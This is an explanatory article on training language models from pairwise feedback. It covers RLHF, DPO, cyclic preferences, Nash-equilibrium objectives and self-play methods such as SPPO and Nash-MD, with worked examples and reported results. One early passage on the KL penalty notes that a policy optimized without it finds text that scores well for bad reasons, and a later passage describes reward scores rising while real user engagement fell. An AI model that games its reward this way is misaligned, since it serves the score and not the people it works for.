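# Self-play and Nash-equilibrium training of language models from pairwise feedback

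## How are language models trained on pairwise comparisons?

Self-play training improves a language model by comparing its own answers with each other. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and an update makes the winning response more likely. Some of these methods treat the procedure as a two-player game and aim for its Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that no other model beats more than half the time. They developed from an older way of training on comparisons and use most of its formulas.

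Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The trained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. One remedy is to have people write example answers for it to imitate. Another is to train it on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that these judgements are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

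### Policies, judges and win rates

Given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", a language model could produce response A, "Sunlight is a mix of colours. Air bounces the blue part around more than the red, so blue light comes at you from all over the sky", or response B, "Rayleigh scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength." The two responses have different probabilities. In this sense, the model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

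The judge that compares the responses can be a group of people, a model trained on people's choices, another language model, or the model itself. Most people would probably pick A for a ten-year-old, but some would pick B. Suppose that 73 in 100 pick A. The preference function then gives P(A ≻ B | x) = 0.73 and P(B ≻ A | x) = 0.27, since the two must add up to one. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) interpret the preference function as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. A probability is suitable because judges disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the labelers OpenAI hired to help train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

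The win rate extends the idea from two responses to two policies. It is the probability that the judge prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′, averaged over prompts:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[ P(y ≻ y′ | x) ], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

Suppose π answers the sky question with A 90% of the time and B otherwise, while π′ gives A 20% of the time. If two identical answers count as half a win for each, π wins 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.73 + 0.02 × 0.27 + 0.08 × 0.5, or about 66% of comparisons.

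### The reward-model route

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues carried it out in three steps. They first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on demonstrations written by labelers. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and the researchers trained a reward model on those pairs. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). In the last step, the language model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring responses.

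A model that scores one response at a time can learn from comparisons only with some assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)] = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. If A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the figure in the example above. Scores of 11 and 10 would give the same result. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 0 gives one half. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the collected pairs, where y_w is the response the judge preferred and y_l the one it rejected.

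Simply maximizing the reward would be risky. The reward model is an approximation fitted to certain responses, and a policy free to go anywhere will find text that scores well for bad reasons. The objective therefore contains a penalty:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The reference policy π_ref is a fixed copy of the model, normally taken after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves some variety in the responses, which would otherwise shrink towards a single high-scoring answer.

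The method worked well enough to become the default. In 2022, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3, which was the same size. Bradley–Terry reward models are still in use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a social chat model at Meta that were trained with them.

### Direct Preference Optimization

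The penalized objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to remove the separate reward model. Losses for the preference game reuse the same derivation with a different quantity in place of the reward.

Fix a prompt. Maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the average, over responses drawn from π, of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new policy that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β:

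π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the quantity to minimize into KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, only where the two distributions coincide, so the optimum is π\* itself.

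If the reference policy produces A and B with probability 0.5 each, and A scores 1 and B scores 0, then the optimal policy produces A with probability 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.88 when β = 0.5. When β = 0.1, it almost never produces B.

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it runs over every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

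The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z terms cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of π\* gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

L = −E log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

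Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO replaces reinforcement learning with something close to ordinary classification, and it uses a formula to compute scores from the policy instead of training a separate reward network. It still assumes that every response has a single score.

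### Preferences that run in a circle

One criticism of this approach is that a single score per response cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses to show that a cycle can arise without any individual being inconsistent. A third of readers always prefer y₂ to y₁, another third always prefer y₁ to y₃, and the rest always prefer y₃ to y₂. Each reader has no preference on the other two pairs and chooses at random. Across the population, y₂ then beats y₁ with probability (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3. With the same probability, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂.

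Scores that matched these majorities would have to satisfy r(y₂) > r(y₁) > r(y₃) > r(y₂), which is impossible. With equal amounts of data on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a probability of one half for every comparison. The fit is also sensitive to small changes in the majorities. If the majority that prefers y₂ to y₁ is slightly smaller than the other two, y₁ gets a slightly higher score than the other responses. A policy that maximizes reward without a penalty will then always answer y₁, although nearly two in three readers prefer y₂. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that such a population may have no Condorcet winner, meaning no response that beats each of the others head to head. It is then unclear what "the best response" means, and the Nash equilibrium is one proposed alternative target.

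How often this happens is less certain. Most recent measurements are of language models acting as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in all four scenarios it tested with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It generally found more cycles when the compared models were close in quality, and it also found more when the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls the problem pervasive, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of only 0.020 in one set of GPT-4o labels, and negligible rates for some ways of extracting a judgement.

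These results may not hold for people. A weak judge that cannot tell two similar answers apart may produce cycles because of noise and bias, and a training method gains nothing by modeling those cycles accurately. The cycle in the example, by contrast, comes from real differences between readers. The argument against a single score is therefore sound in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on whose preferences the judge reflects.

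### Comparisons that go stale

The other complaint is that reward models go out of date as the language model trains. Developers collect comparisons between responses from one version of the model and train on them, which changes the model until it writes responses unlike any in the data. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, describe reward functions as quickly becoming "stale". Munos and colleagues make the related theoretical point that, even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated the responses, because each score reflects how a response compares with the others in the pool. A preference model that takes both responses as input largely avoids this dependence in theory, although with finite data it can still err on unfamiliar text.

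Nie and colleagues measured the effect at Meta. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted the preferred response 72.5% of the time on the September batch. Its accuracy on the next three batches, from October to December, was 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model retrained with the December data reached 74.2% on the December batch. Some of the drop probably came from changes in the users' conversations rather than in the policy.

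Training can push too hard on such scores, as it did with one version of the chat model. The reward model scored that version's responses above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual range, yet in a live test users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team afterwards treated reward-model win rates above 65% as a warning. It kept using Bradley–Terry scores and continued to collect new comparisons and retrain, an option Ouyang and colleagues had described in 2022. Staleness is therefore a reason to collect fresh data, but is not by itself a reason to reformulate training as a game.

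Rosset and colleagues distinguish three training regimes, which differ in how fresh their data are. Offline training, such as DPO in its original form, uses a fixed dataset and never samples from the current policy. Purely on-policy training samples responses from the latest policy, updates it at once and discards the data. Batched on-policy training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates a very large batch of responses, the judge compares them, and the policy trains on the results for many steps, perhaps going through them several times. Rosset and colleagues admit that the name "batched on-policy" is loose, since their own batches also contain responses from a stronger teacher model.

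Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much freshness is worth. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with the DPO loss and varied how often the copy that generates responses received the newest weights. A fixed reward model scored every response, so the responses could go stale but the scorer was the same throughout. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, they reported win rates adjusted for answer length:

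| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every step | 83.1% |

The judge in the table was an older version of GPT-4. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figures were lower but the gap was still large. There was also a gap in mathematics, where a program checks the final answer instead of a judge. Accuracy on the Math500 test was 47.4% at the start, 53.7% after offline training and 58.9% after training that sampled with new weights every 100 steps. Most of the benefit evidently does not require resampling after each update. This is encouraging for batched training, though a round over a whole dataset is much longer than even 100 steps.

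### Self-play in games and in language

A model that keeps generating its own training data is already close to self-play, a method long used in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules and started from random play. One neural network guided the moves of both sides. Each finished game was scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and training adjusted the network to predict that score better and to favour the moves that its search had found strong. The improved network then played the next games. AlphaZero lost no games in a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program.

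A language model can play against itself, much as a chess program does, by writing two responses to the same prompt. The better response wins. Chess rules determine who has won a game, but a judge has to decide which of two explanations of the sky is better for a ten-year-old. If the judge favors long answers, the longer response is more likely to win.

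## What does it mean for a model to be a Nash equilibrium of preferences?

A preference function is enough to define a game. Two players choose policies π and π′, both policies answer the same prompt, and the judge picks the better response. The first player's payoff is the win rate P(π ≻ π′), and the second player's is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs add up to one, so the game is constant-sum and a player can gain only what the other loses. The game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies and swapping their policies swaps their payoffs.

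A cautious player chooses the policy whose worst result is best:

π\* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

The inner minimum finds the opponent that does best against π, and the outer maximum finds the policy whose best opponent gains least against it. Munos and colleagues trained toward this policy instead of the one with the highest reward.

π\* wins at least half the time against any opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent can always copy it, and a policy wins exactly half the time against itself. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, in a constant-sum game where players may randomize, a player who has to reveal a policy first can guarantee as much as one who chooses second. The second player can guarantee one half by copying, so the first player can too. If both players use π\*, neither gains by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

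If a policy can be any distribution over responses, the guarantee holds on every prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so the guarantee may fail on some of them.

### Solving a cycle of three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.8 and C to A with probability 0.7. Each row below gives one response's chance of winning.

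| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In this example, any policy that always gives the same answer can be beaten more than half the time. A policy's exploitability is the amount by which the best counter-policy's win rate exceeds one half. C beats A 70% of the time, so always answering A has an exploitability of 0.2. The exploitability is 0.3 for always answering C and 0.4 for always answering B.

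A mixture can do better. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. If the equilibrium uses all three, each of them must win exactly half the time against the mixture. Otherwise an opponent could switch to the one that wins more. Subtracting one half from every entry in the table gives three equations:

- for A: 0.4b − 0.2c = 0
- for B: −0.4a + 0.3c = 0
- for C: 0.2a − 0.3b = 0

The first equation gives c = 2b and the third gives a = 1.5b. Since the probabilities add up to one, b = 2/9, a = 3/9 and c = 4/9. Against this mixture, A wins 3/9 × 0.5 + 2/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0.3 = 0.5 of its comparisons, B wins 3/9 × 0.1 + 2/9 × 0.5 + 4/9 × 0.8 = 0.5, and C wins 3/9 × 0.7 + 2/9 × 0.2 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 0.5. An opponent that mixes the responses averages these win rates and so also wins half the time. No policy therefore beats the mixture.

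C is the most frequent answer, although B beats it 80% of the time. An opponent who answers B to exploit this will often face A, which beats B 90% of the time. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two.

A reward maximizer would again always give a single answer. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores A about 0.41 above both B and C, so the policy picks A, which loses to C in 70% of comparisons.

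### A voting rule with several names

Voting theorists studied this solution decades before it was used to train language models. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "minimax winner" and traces it to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984), among others. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, also calls it a maximal lottery. This is a lottery over the candidates, determined by the voters' pairwise majorities, that no other lottery beats on average.

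Alternatives that pick a single winner handle cyclic preferences poorly. One such alternative is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. In an example by Swamy and colleagues with four options a, b, c and d, two options tie for Copeland winner, and a, c and d form a cycle. The minimax winner gives each of those three a probability of one third. If two populations have the same minimax winner, merging them does not change it, which is useful when combining datasets.

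The idea reached machine learning through dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Dudík and colleagues called the solution a von Neumann winner in 2015. Munos and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023 under the name Nash learning from human feedback. Swamy and colleagues then proved that a single policy can find the equilibrium by training against itself, without a second model. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, not language.

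### When every response has a score

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the game has the same solution as reward maximization without a penalty. Suppose one response, y\*, has a higher score than every other response y. Then r(y\*) − r(y) is positive, so y\* beats y with probability σ( r(y\*) − r(y) ), which is above one half. A policy that always answers y\* therefore wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes answers something else, so the unique equilibrium is to answer y\* every time.

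This holds for any preference function with a Condorcet winner, whether or not the preferences come from scores. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no exact ties, an equilibrium with a single response exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Weaker responses may still form a cycle, but the cycle does not affect the equilibrium.

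The agreement with reward maximization depends on the policy being free to choose any response. Munos and colleagues point out that maximizing a correct Bradley–Terry score can still conflict with maximizing preference. For example, suppose we must choose between two models. The first always writes responses with a score of 1, while the second writes a response with a score of 10 one time in five and a score of 0 otherwise. The second model has a higher average reward (2 against 1), but the judge prefers the first model's response in about 58% of comparisons, because a response counts as only one win however large its lead in score. Trained networks are always restricted to some degree, so the two objectives can differ in practice even when the preferences contain no cycles.

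### The regularized game

As in the reward-model route, developers want the policy to stay near a reference policy. Munos and colleagues therefore also defined a regularized game, in which each player pays a penalty for its own distance from the reference. The first player maximizes and the second minimizes

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

This game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players use the same policy in it. Once the opponent's policy is fixed at π\*, the first player faces the penalized reward problem behind DPO, with the response's win rate against π\* as its reward. The earlier derivation then gives

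π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( P(y ≻ π\* | x)/τ ) / Z(x).

Unlike in the DPO case, π\* appears on both sides of this formula, so the formula doesn't give the solution directly. Training algorithms such as Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD move toward the solution step by step.

The table shows what τ does in the three-response example when the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

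| τ | A | B | C | Best counter-response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 22.5% | 38.3% | 51.3% |
| 0.01 | 34.1% | 21.9% | 44.0% | 50.2% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 44.4% | 50.0% |

With a large τ the policy stays close to the reference, and as τ shrinks it approaches the equilibrium of the original game. Along the way, A, the response that does best against an even mixture, first gains probability and then loses it to C.

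The guarantee changes too. Because J(π\*, π) is at least one half for every π,

P(π\* ≻ π) ≥ ½ − τ [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) ].

The regularized equilibrium can lose more than half of its comparisons, but only to policies that lie further from the reference than it does.

With regularization, the game and reward maximization have different solutions even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. In the sky example, maximizing the penalized reward with β = 0.1 gives a model that almost never produces B, while the regularized game with τ = 0.1 gives one that produces it about 9% of the time. The same penalty has a stronger effect in the game because a win rate cannot exceed one, whereas a difference in scores has no upper limit.

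### How often do preferences run in a circle?

The case for the new target depends largely on preferences being cyclic, and the evidence on how common cycles are is mixed. Munos and colleagues say researchers have long studied whether individual people have cyclic preferences. For groups, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of a population that hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also cite a real case that Kurrild-Klitgaard documented in 2001.

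*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) reports a much higher figure. They collected twenty responses to each prompt, five from each of four small models, and found at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts. Their judge, however, was an equal-weight vote of five reward models trained on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with the last two counted as faults. This design makes conflict likely. Three of the five reward models also agreed with the human ratings only 59% to 61% of the time, which adds noise. And twenty responses contain 1,140 groups of three, so even a low rate of cycles per group would affect many prompts.

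Liu and colleagues make the strongest theoretical claim about preference cycles. They show that, without ties, a reward function can order every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They then suppose that at least three labelers independently draw random rankings of n responses. The rankings are either all equally likely or follow a Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight and fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero slowly, roughly as 1/√n with three labelers.

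The conclusion that reward models will almost always fail to represent human preferences is broader than the assumptions support. Under the Luce model, a labeler ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score log λ. Preferences in the population of labelers therefore contain no cycle. Cycles appear in the panel's majority votes because a panel of fixed size judges an ever larger number of responses of similar quality, and some of those majorities go against the population's preference by chance. With more labelers and the same responses, the majorities would settle into the order of the weights λ. The result is a good reason not to read too much into the votes of three people, but it does not show that preferences in the wider population are cyclic.

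### Which properties does the equilibrium guarantee?

Where real cycles exist, the equilibrium has properties that reward maximization lacks. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, every equilibrium of the unregularized game puts all its probability on the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. An equilibrium can also leave out some members of the set. In one example from Liu and colleagues, four responses form a cycle, and the only equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth zero.

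In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), Shi, Liu and colleagues asked how much of this depends on using the raw preference probability as the payoff. They replaced P with Ψ(P) for an arbitrary function Ψ, again assuming no ties. The game selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one if and only if

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t above one half, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below one half.

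Only the direction of each majority matters, so a judge that reports 0.6 when the true value is 0.9 still leads to the right winner. If Ψ is continuous at ½, it must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) to keep the policy inside the Smith set. The log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) and P itself meet both conditions.

The added condition requires the judge's probabilities for y over y′ and for y′ over y to add up to one. This matters in practice because a trained judge is itself a distorted version of the true preferences. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee the condition. For example, a language model that favors whichever answer comes first violates it. Presenting the answers in both orders and averaging the results makes the probabilities add up to one.

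### What does a 50% guarantee give a minority?

The win rate is an average over annotators, so the guarantee doesn't apply to each annotator individually. Suppose 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The equilibrium policy always answers A, as it would even if the majority were only 51%. It wins 60% of comparisons with B, but the other 40% of people never get the response they prefer.

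This weakens an argument that Swamy and colleagues make against reward models. They describe two options that each satisfy half of the population. A small error in the data gives one option a slightly higher reward, and the trained policy then serves only the half that prefers it. But the same error would also lead the unregularized game to favor one option, since a preference of 0.501 is enough to make that option a Condorcet winner.

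The equilibrium behaves differently when majority preferences form a cycle, as in Munos and colleagues' example with three types of reader. If the share of the type that prefers y₂ to y₁ falls from 1/3 to 1/3 − ε, the equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ a probability of 1/3 − ε. It changes gradually with the population, whereas the reward maximizer jumps from one response to another. The equilibrium therefore preserves variety in a cycle, but not when the majority consistently favors one response, unless regularization keeps some.

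One might instead want preference matching, where the policy answers A as often as people prefer it, 60% of the time in the example. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable transformation of pairwise preferences guarantees that the game has a unique equilibrium equal to such a policy, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

The game also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Liu and colleagues describe five labelers, of whom two rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃ and three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. The Condorcet winner is y₃, so the equilibrium policy always produces y₃. A fitted reward model scores y₁ highest, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure of the reward model. Yet y₁ is everyone's first or second choice, while two of the five put y₃ last. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the majority values y₃ at 1 and y₁ at 0.9, and the minority values them at 0 and 1. Average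 satisfaction is then 0.6 with y₃ and 0.94 with y₁, though other values could make y₃ the better choice.

Distortion measures this kind of loss as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average satisfaction and the average that a method achieves. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang applied the measure to alignment methods in 2025. Some loss is unavoidable for any method that uses only rankings, because rankings do not determine which set of numbers is true. Whether y₃ or y₁ is the right answer depends on whether one cares more about majorities or about average satisfaction, and the Nash equilibrium prioritizes majorities.

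### Letting one player move first

A policy that answers at random among conflicting options may be unwelcome where users expect consistency. Pásztor and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of play. In their game, named after Stackelberg's model of sequential competition, a Leader writes a response y and a Follower sees it before writing its own response y′. The Leader's policy π and the Follower's policy ω solve

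max_π min_ω E[ P(y ≻ y′ | x) + τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

Without the penalties, the Leader has no reason to randomize, because the Follower sees the actual response. The Leader picks the response with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. In the three-response example, A's lowest win rate is 30% (against C), C's is 20% (against B) and B's is 10% (against A), so the Leader answers A and the Follower replies C.

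The Leader gives up the 50% guarantee in exchange for a definite answer. This helps when a user rejects that answer and asks for another, because the Follower can move around the cycle, each time offering the response that beats the last one. Pásztor and colleagues calculate the chance that a user sees their favorite of three responses when each is equally likely to be the favorite. Independent draws from the Nash equilibrium include it 56% of the time within two attempts and 70% within three, compared with 67% and 100% for a Leader and a Follower. Part of this advantage comes from not repeating an answer, and a Nash-trained model could also avoid repeats if it were given its earlier attempts.

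In an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, one network played both Leader and Follower under different prompts. The Leader's responses tied with those of a model trained by Nash-MD, and the Follower's revisions won 59% of comparisons with that model. The judge was the same five-attribute preference model that had supplied the training signal, and each revision required generating a second response.

### More than two players

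Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the game to n policies. They argue that a single opponent represents a varied group of annotators poorly. Each policy π_i maximizes

E[ P( y_i ≻ {y_j : j ≠ i} | x ) ] − τ KL(π_i ‖ π_ref),

where the preference function now gives the probability that the judge picks y_i from the whole group. All players use the same policy at the symmetric equilibrium, so each wins with probability 1/n. For n = 2 this is the familiar one half.

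The training update that Wu and colleagues derive uses a simpler payoff, the average of a response's pairwise win rates against the other policies. This payoff leaves the symmetric equilibrium unchanged. If every opponent plays π\*, the average is just the win rate against π\*, so the condition that no player can do better is the same as in the two-player game. The path of training does change, however. In practice the opponents are earlier versions of the model, and the loss compares the new policy with a weighted combination of them, which may make the updates steadier.

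Their experiments do not test the claim about varied preferences either. A reward model supplied the training feedback, so the comparisons contained no cycles, and better treatment of intransitive preferences cannot explain the multiplayer method's gains. The method scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 56.1% for the best two-player method in the comparison. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended instructions, the scores were 52.3% and 48.0%.

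## How does one model play both sides of the game?

Swamy and colleagues use the symmetry of the two-player game to prove that training one model is enough to find its equilibrium. The more obvious approach, which early work on dueling bandits took, is to train two players. Two language models would answer the same prompts, and each would learn to beat the other. Swamy and colleagues point out that, for large networks, this training is notoriously unstable and requires fitting both models in memory.

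### Why the second player is redundant

If both players start from the same policy π₁ and use the same update rule, the second player is always an exact copy of the first, so only one model needs to be trained. In the first round, the first player's payoff for a response y is P(y ≻ π₁ | x), the win rate of y against the opponent's policy. The second player's payoff for y is 1 − P(π₁ ≻ y | x), which is the same number because the judge's probabilities for a pair add up to one. Since the payoffs and the update rule are the same, the two policies are still identical in round 2, and the argument repeats for every later round. If the update rule involves random choices, the players can share the same random numbers.

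The argument fails if the judge favors whichever answer comes first, because the two players then get different payoffs for the same response. Averaging the judgements over both orders removes this difference.

### The self-play reward

Since the opponent is a copy, a response's payoff in round t is its expected win rate against the current policy's own responses:

r_t(x, y) = E[ P(y ≻ y′ | x) ], with y′ drawn from π_t.

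This self-play reward lies between 0 and 1. Its average over the policy's own responses is always one half, because a policy ties with itself. A reward above one half means the response is better than what the policy usually writes.

The self-play reward for a response changes whenever the policy does, whereas a reward model's score stays fixed until somebody retrains the model. In the earlier cycle, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.8 and C beats A with probability 0.7. If the policy gives each response a third of the time, the rewards of A, B and C are 0.57, 0.47 and 0.47, so A has the highest reward. If the policy moves to 60% A and 20% each of B and C, the rewards become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.56. C is now the best response because it usually beats A, which the policy now favors.

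Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, since it runs over every text the policy might write. The usual estimate comes from K responses y₁, …, y_K that the policy writes for the same prompt:

r_t(x, y_i) ≈ (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} P(y_i ≻ y_j | x).

Five responses make ten pairs to judge. If the judge only picks a winner, each response's estimated win rate can take just five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), and its standard error is as high as 0.25 for a response of average quality. A judge that returns a probability gives a less noisy estimate.

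The noise may do little harm. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the multiplayer game, compared estimates based on two and on five responses when training Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 28.3% with two responses and 28.5% with five. The unadjusted rates differed more, at 28.2% and 31.0%. But in both cases the team generated five responses and used all of them to pick the best and the worst for training. The comparison therefore tests only the accuracy of the reward estimate, and generating only two responses per prompt might do worse overall.

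### Player, opponent and judge

The term "self-play" describes who plays whom, but not who decides the winner. Three roles are involved. The player is the policy in training. The opponent supplies the responses that the player's responses have to beat. The judge compares them. The player is a language model in every method below except SPO, but the other two roles vary:

- In Swamy and colleagues' method, SPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), the opponent is the policy itself. The judge in their experiments was a rule computed from a simulator.
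- In Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. A preference model trained on human comparisons is the judge.
- In Direct Nash Optimization, or DNO, Rosset and colleagues compared five of the policy's own responses with one another and with a gold response, which came from GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge.
- SPPO, the method of Wu, Sun and colleagues, shares its full name with SPO. The opponent is again the policy itself, which writes five responses per prompt. The judge is PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters that learned from human preference data.
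- Self-Play Fine-Tuning, or SPIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no judge. A human-written answer always counts as the winner and the model's own response as the loser.
- In Self-Rewarding Language Models, by Yuan and colleagues (2024), the model is player, opponent and judge at once.

The choice of opponent affects what the reward measures. With a gold response in the pool, each of the policy's five responses is compared with the other four and with one answer from a stronger model, so its estimated reward no longer comes purely from self-play. In DNO, GPT-4-Turbo also judged its own answers, so any preference for its own style would have entered the training signal.

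The judge matters more for what the model can learn, because an equilibrium is always defined by one particular judge's preferences. SPPO needs no answers from a stronger model, but it still depends on the human judgements used to train PairRM.

### Soft policy iteration

Once each response has a reward, the policy needs an update. Soft policy iteration multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its reward divided by η and then rescales:

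π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · exp( r_t(x, y)/η ) / Z_t(x).

This is the optimal-policy formula from the DPO derivation, with the current policy π_t as the reference and the self-play reward as the reward. The new policy therefore maximizes the win rate against π_t minus η times the KL divergence from π_t. A larger η produces smaller steps. Swamy and colleagues and Wu and colleagues multiply the reward by η, so their η is the inverse of the one here.

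In the three-response example with η = 0.1, one update changes an even mixture to 57.6% A and 21.2% each of B and C. A second update gives 69% A, 3% B and 28% C. C had the highest reward in the second round, but A's reward was also above one half, so the shares of both grew while B's fell.

Soft policy iteration is one way to carry out SPO. Swamy and colleagues' practical version passes the self-play reward to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of their experiments used continuous control tasks, in which a program moves a simulated body and the judge compares whole sequences of movements. They kept a queue of the policy's recent attempts, usually 10 to 100, and rewarded each new attempt with its win rate against the queue. Responses to different prompts are not comparable, so this queue does not work for language models, which have to write at least two responses to every prompt.

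The comparison method was a Bradley–Terry reward model that the team kept retraining on new data, so it did not have the disadvantage of stale comparisons. The results depended on the kind of preference:

- With cyclic preferences over three options, SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium. The reward-model policy typically ended up choosing a single option.
- When the judge preferred whichever attempt had the higher true reward, SPO matched the reward model or learned faster, although such preferences suit a reward model well.
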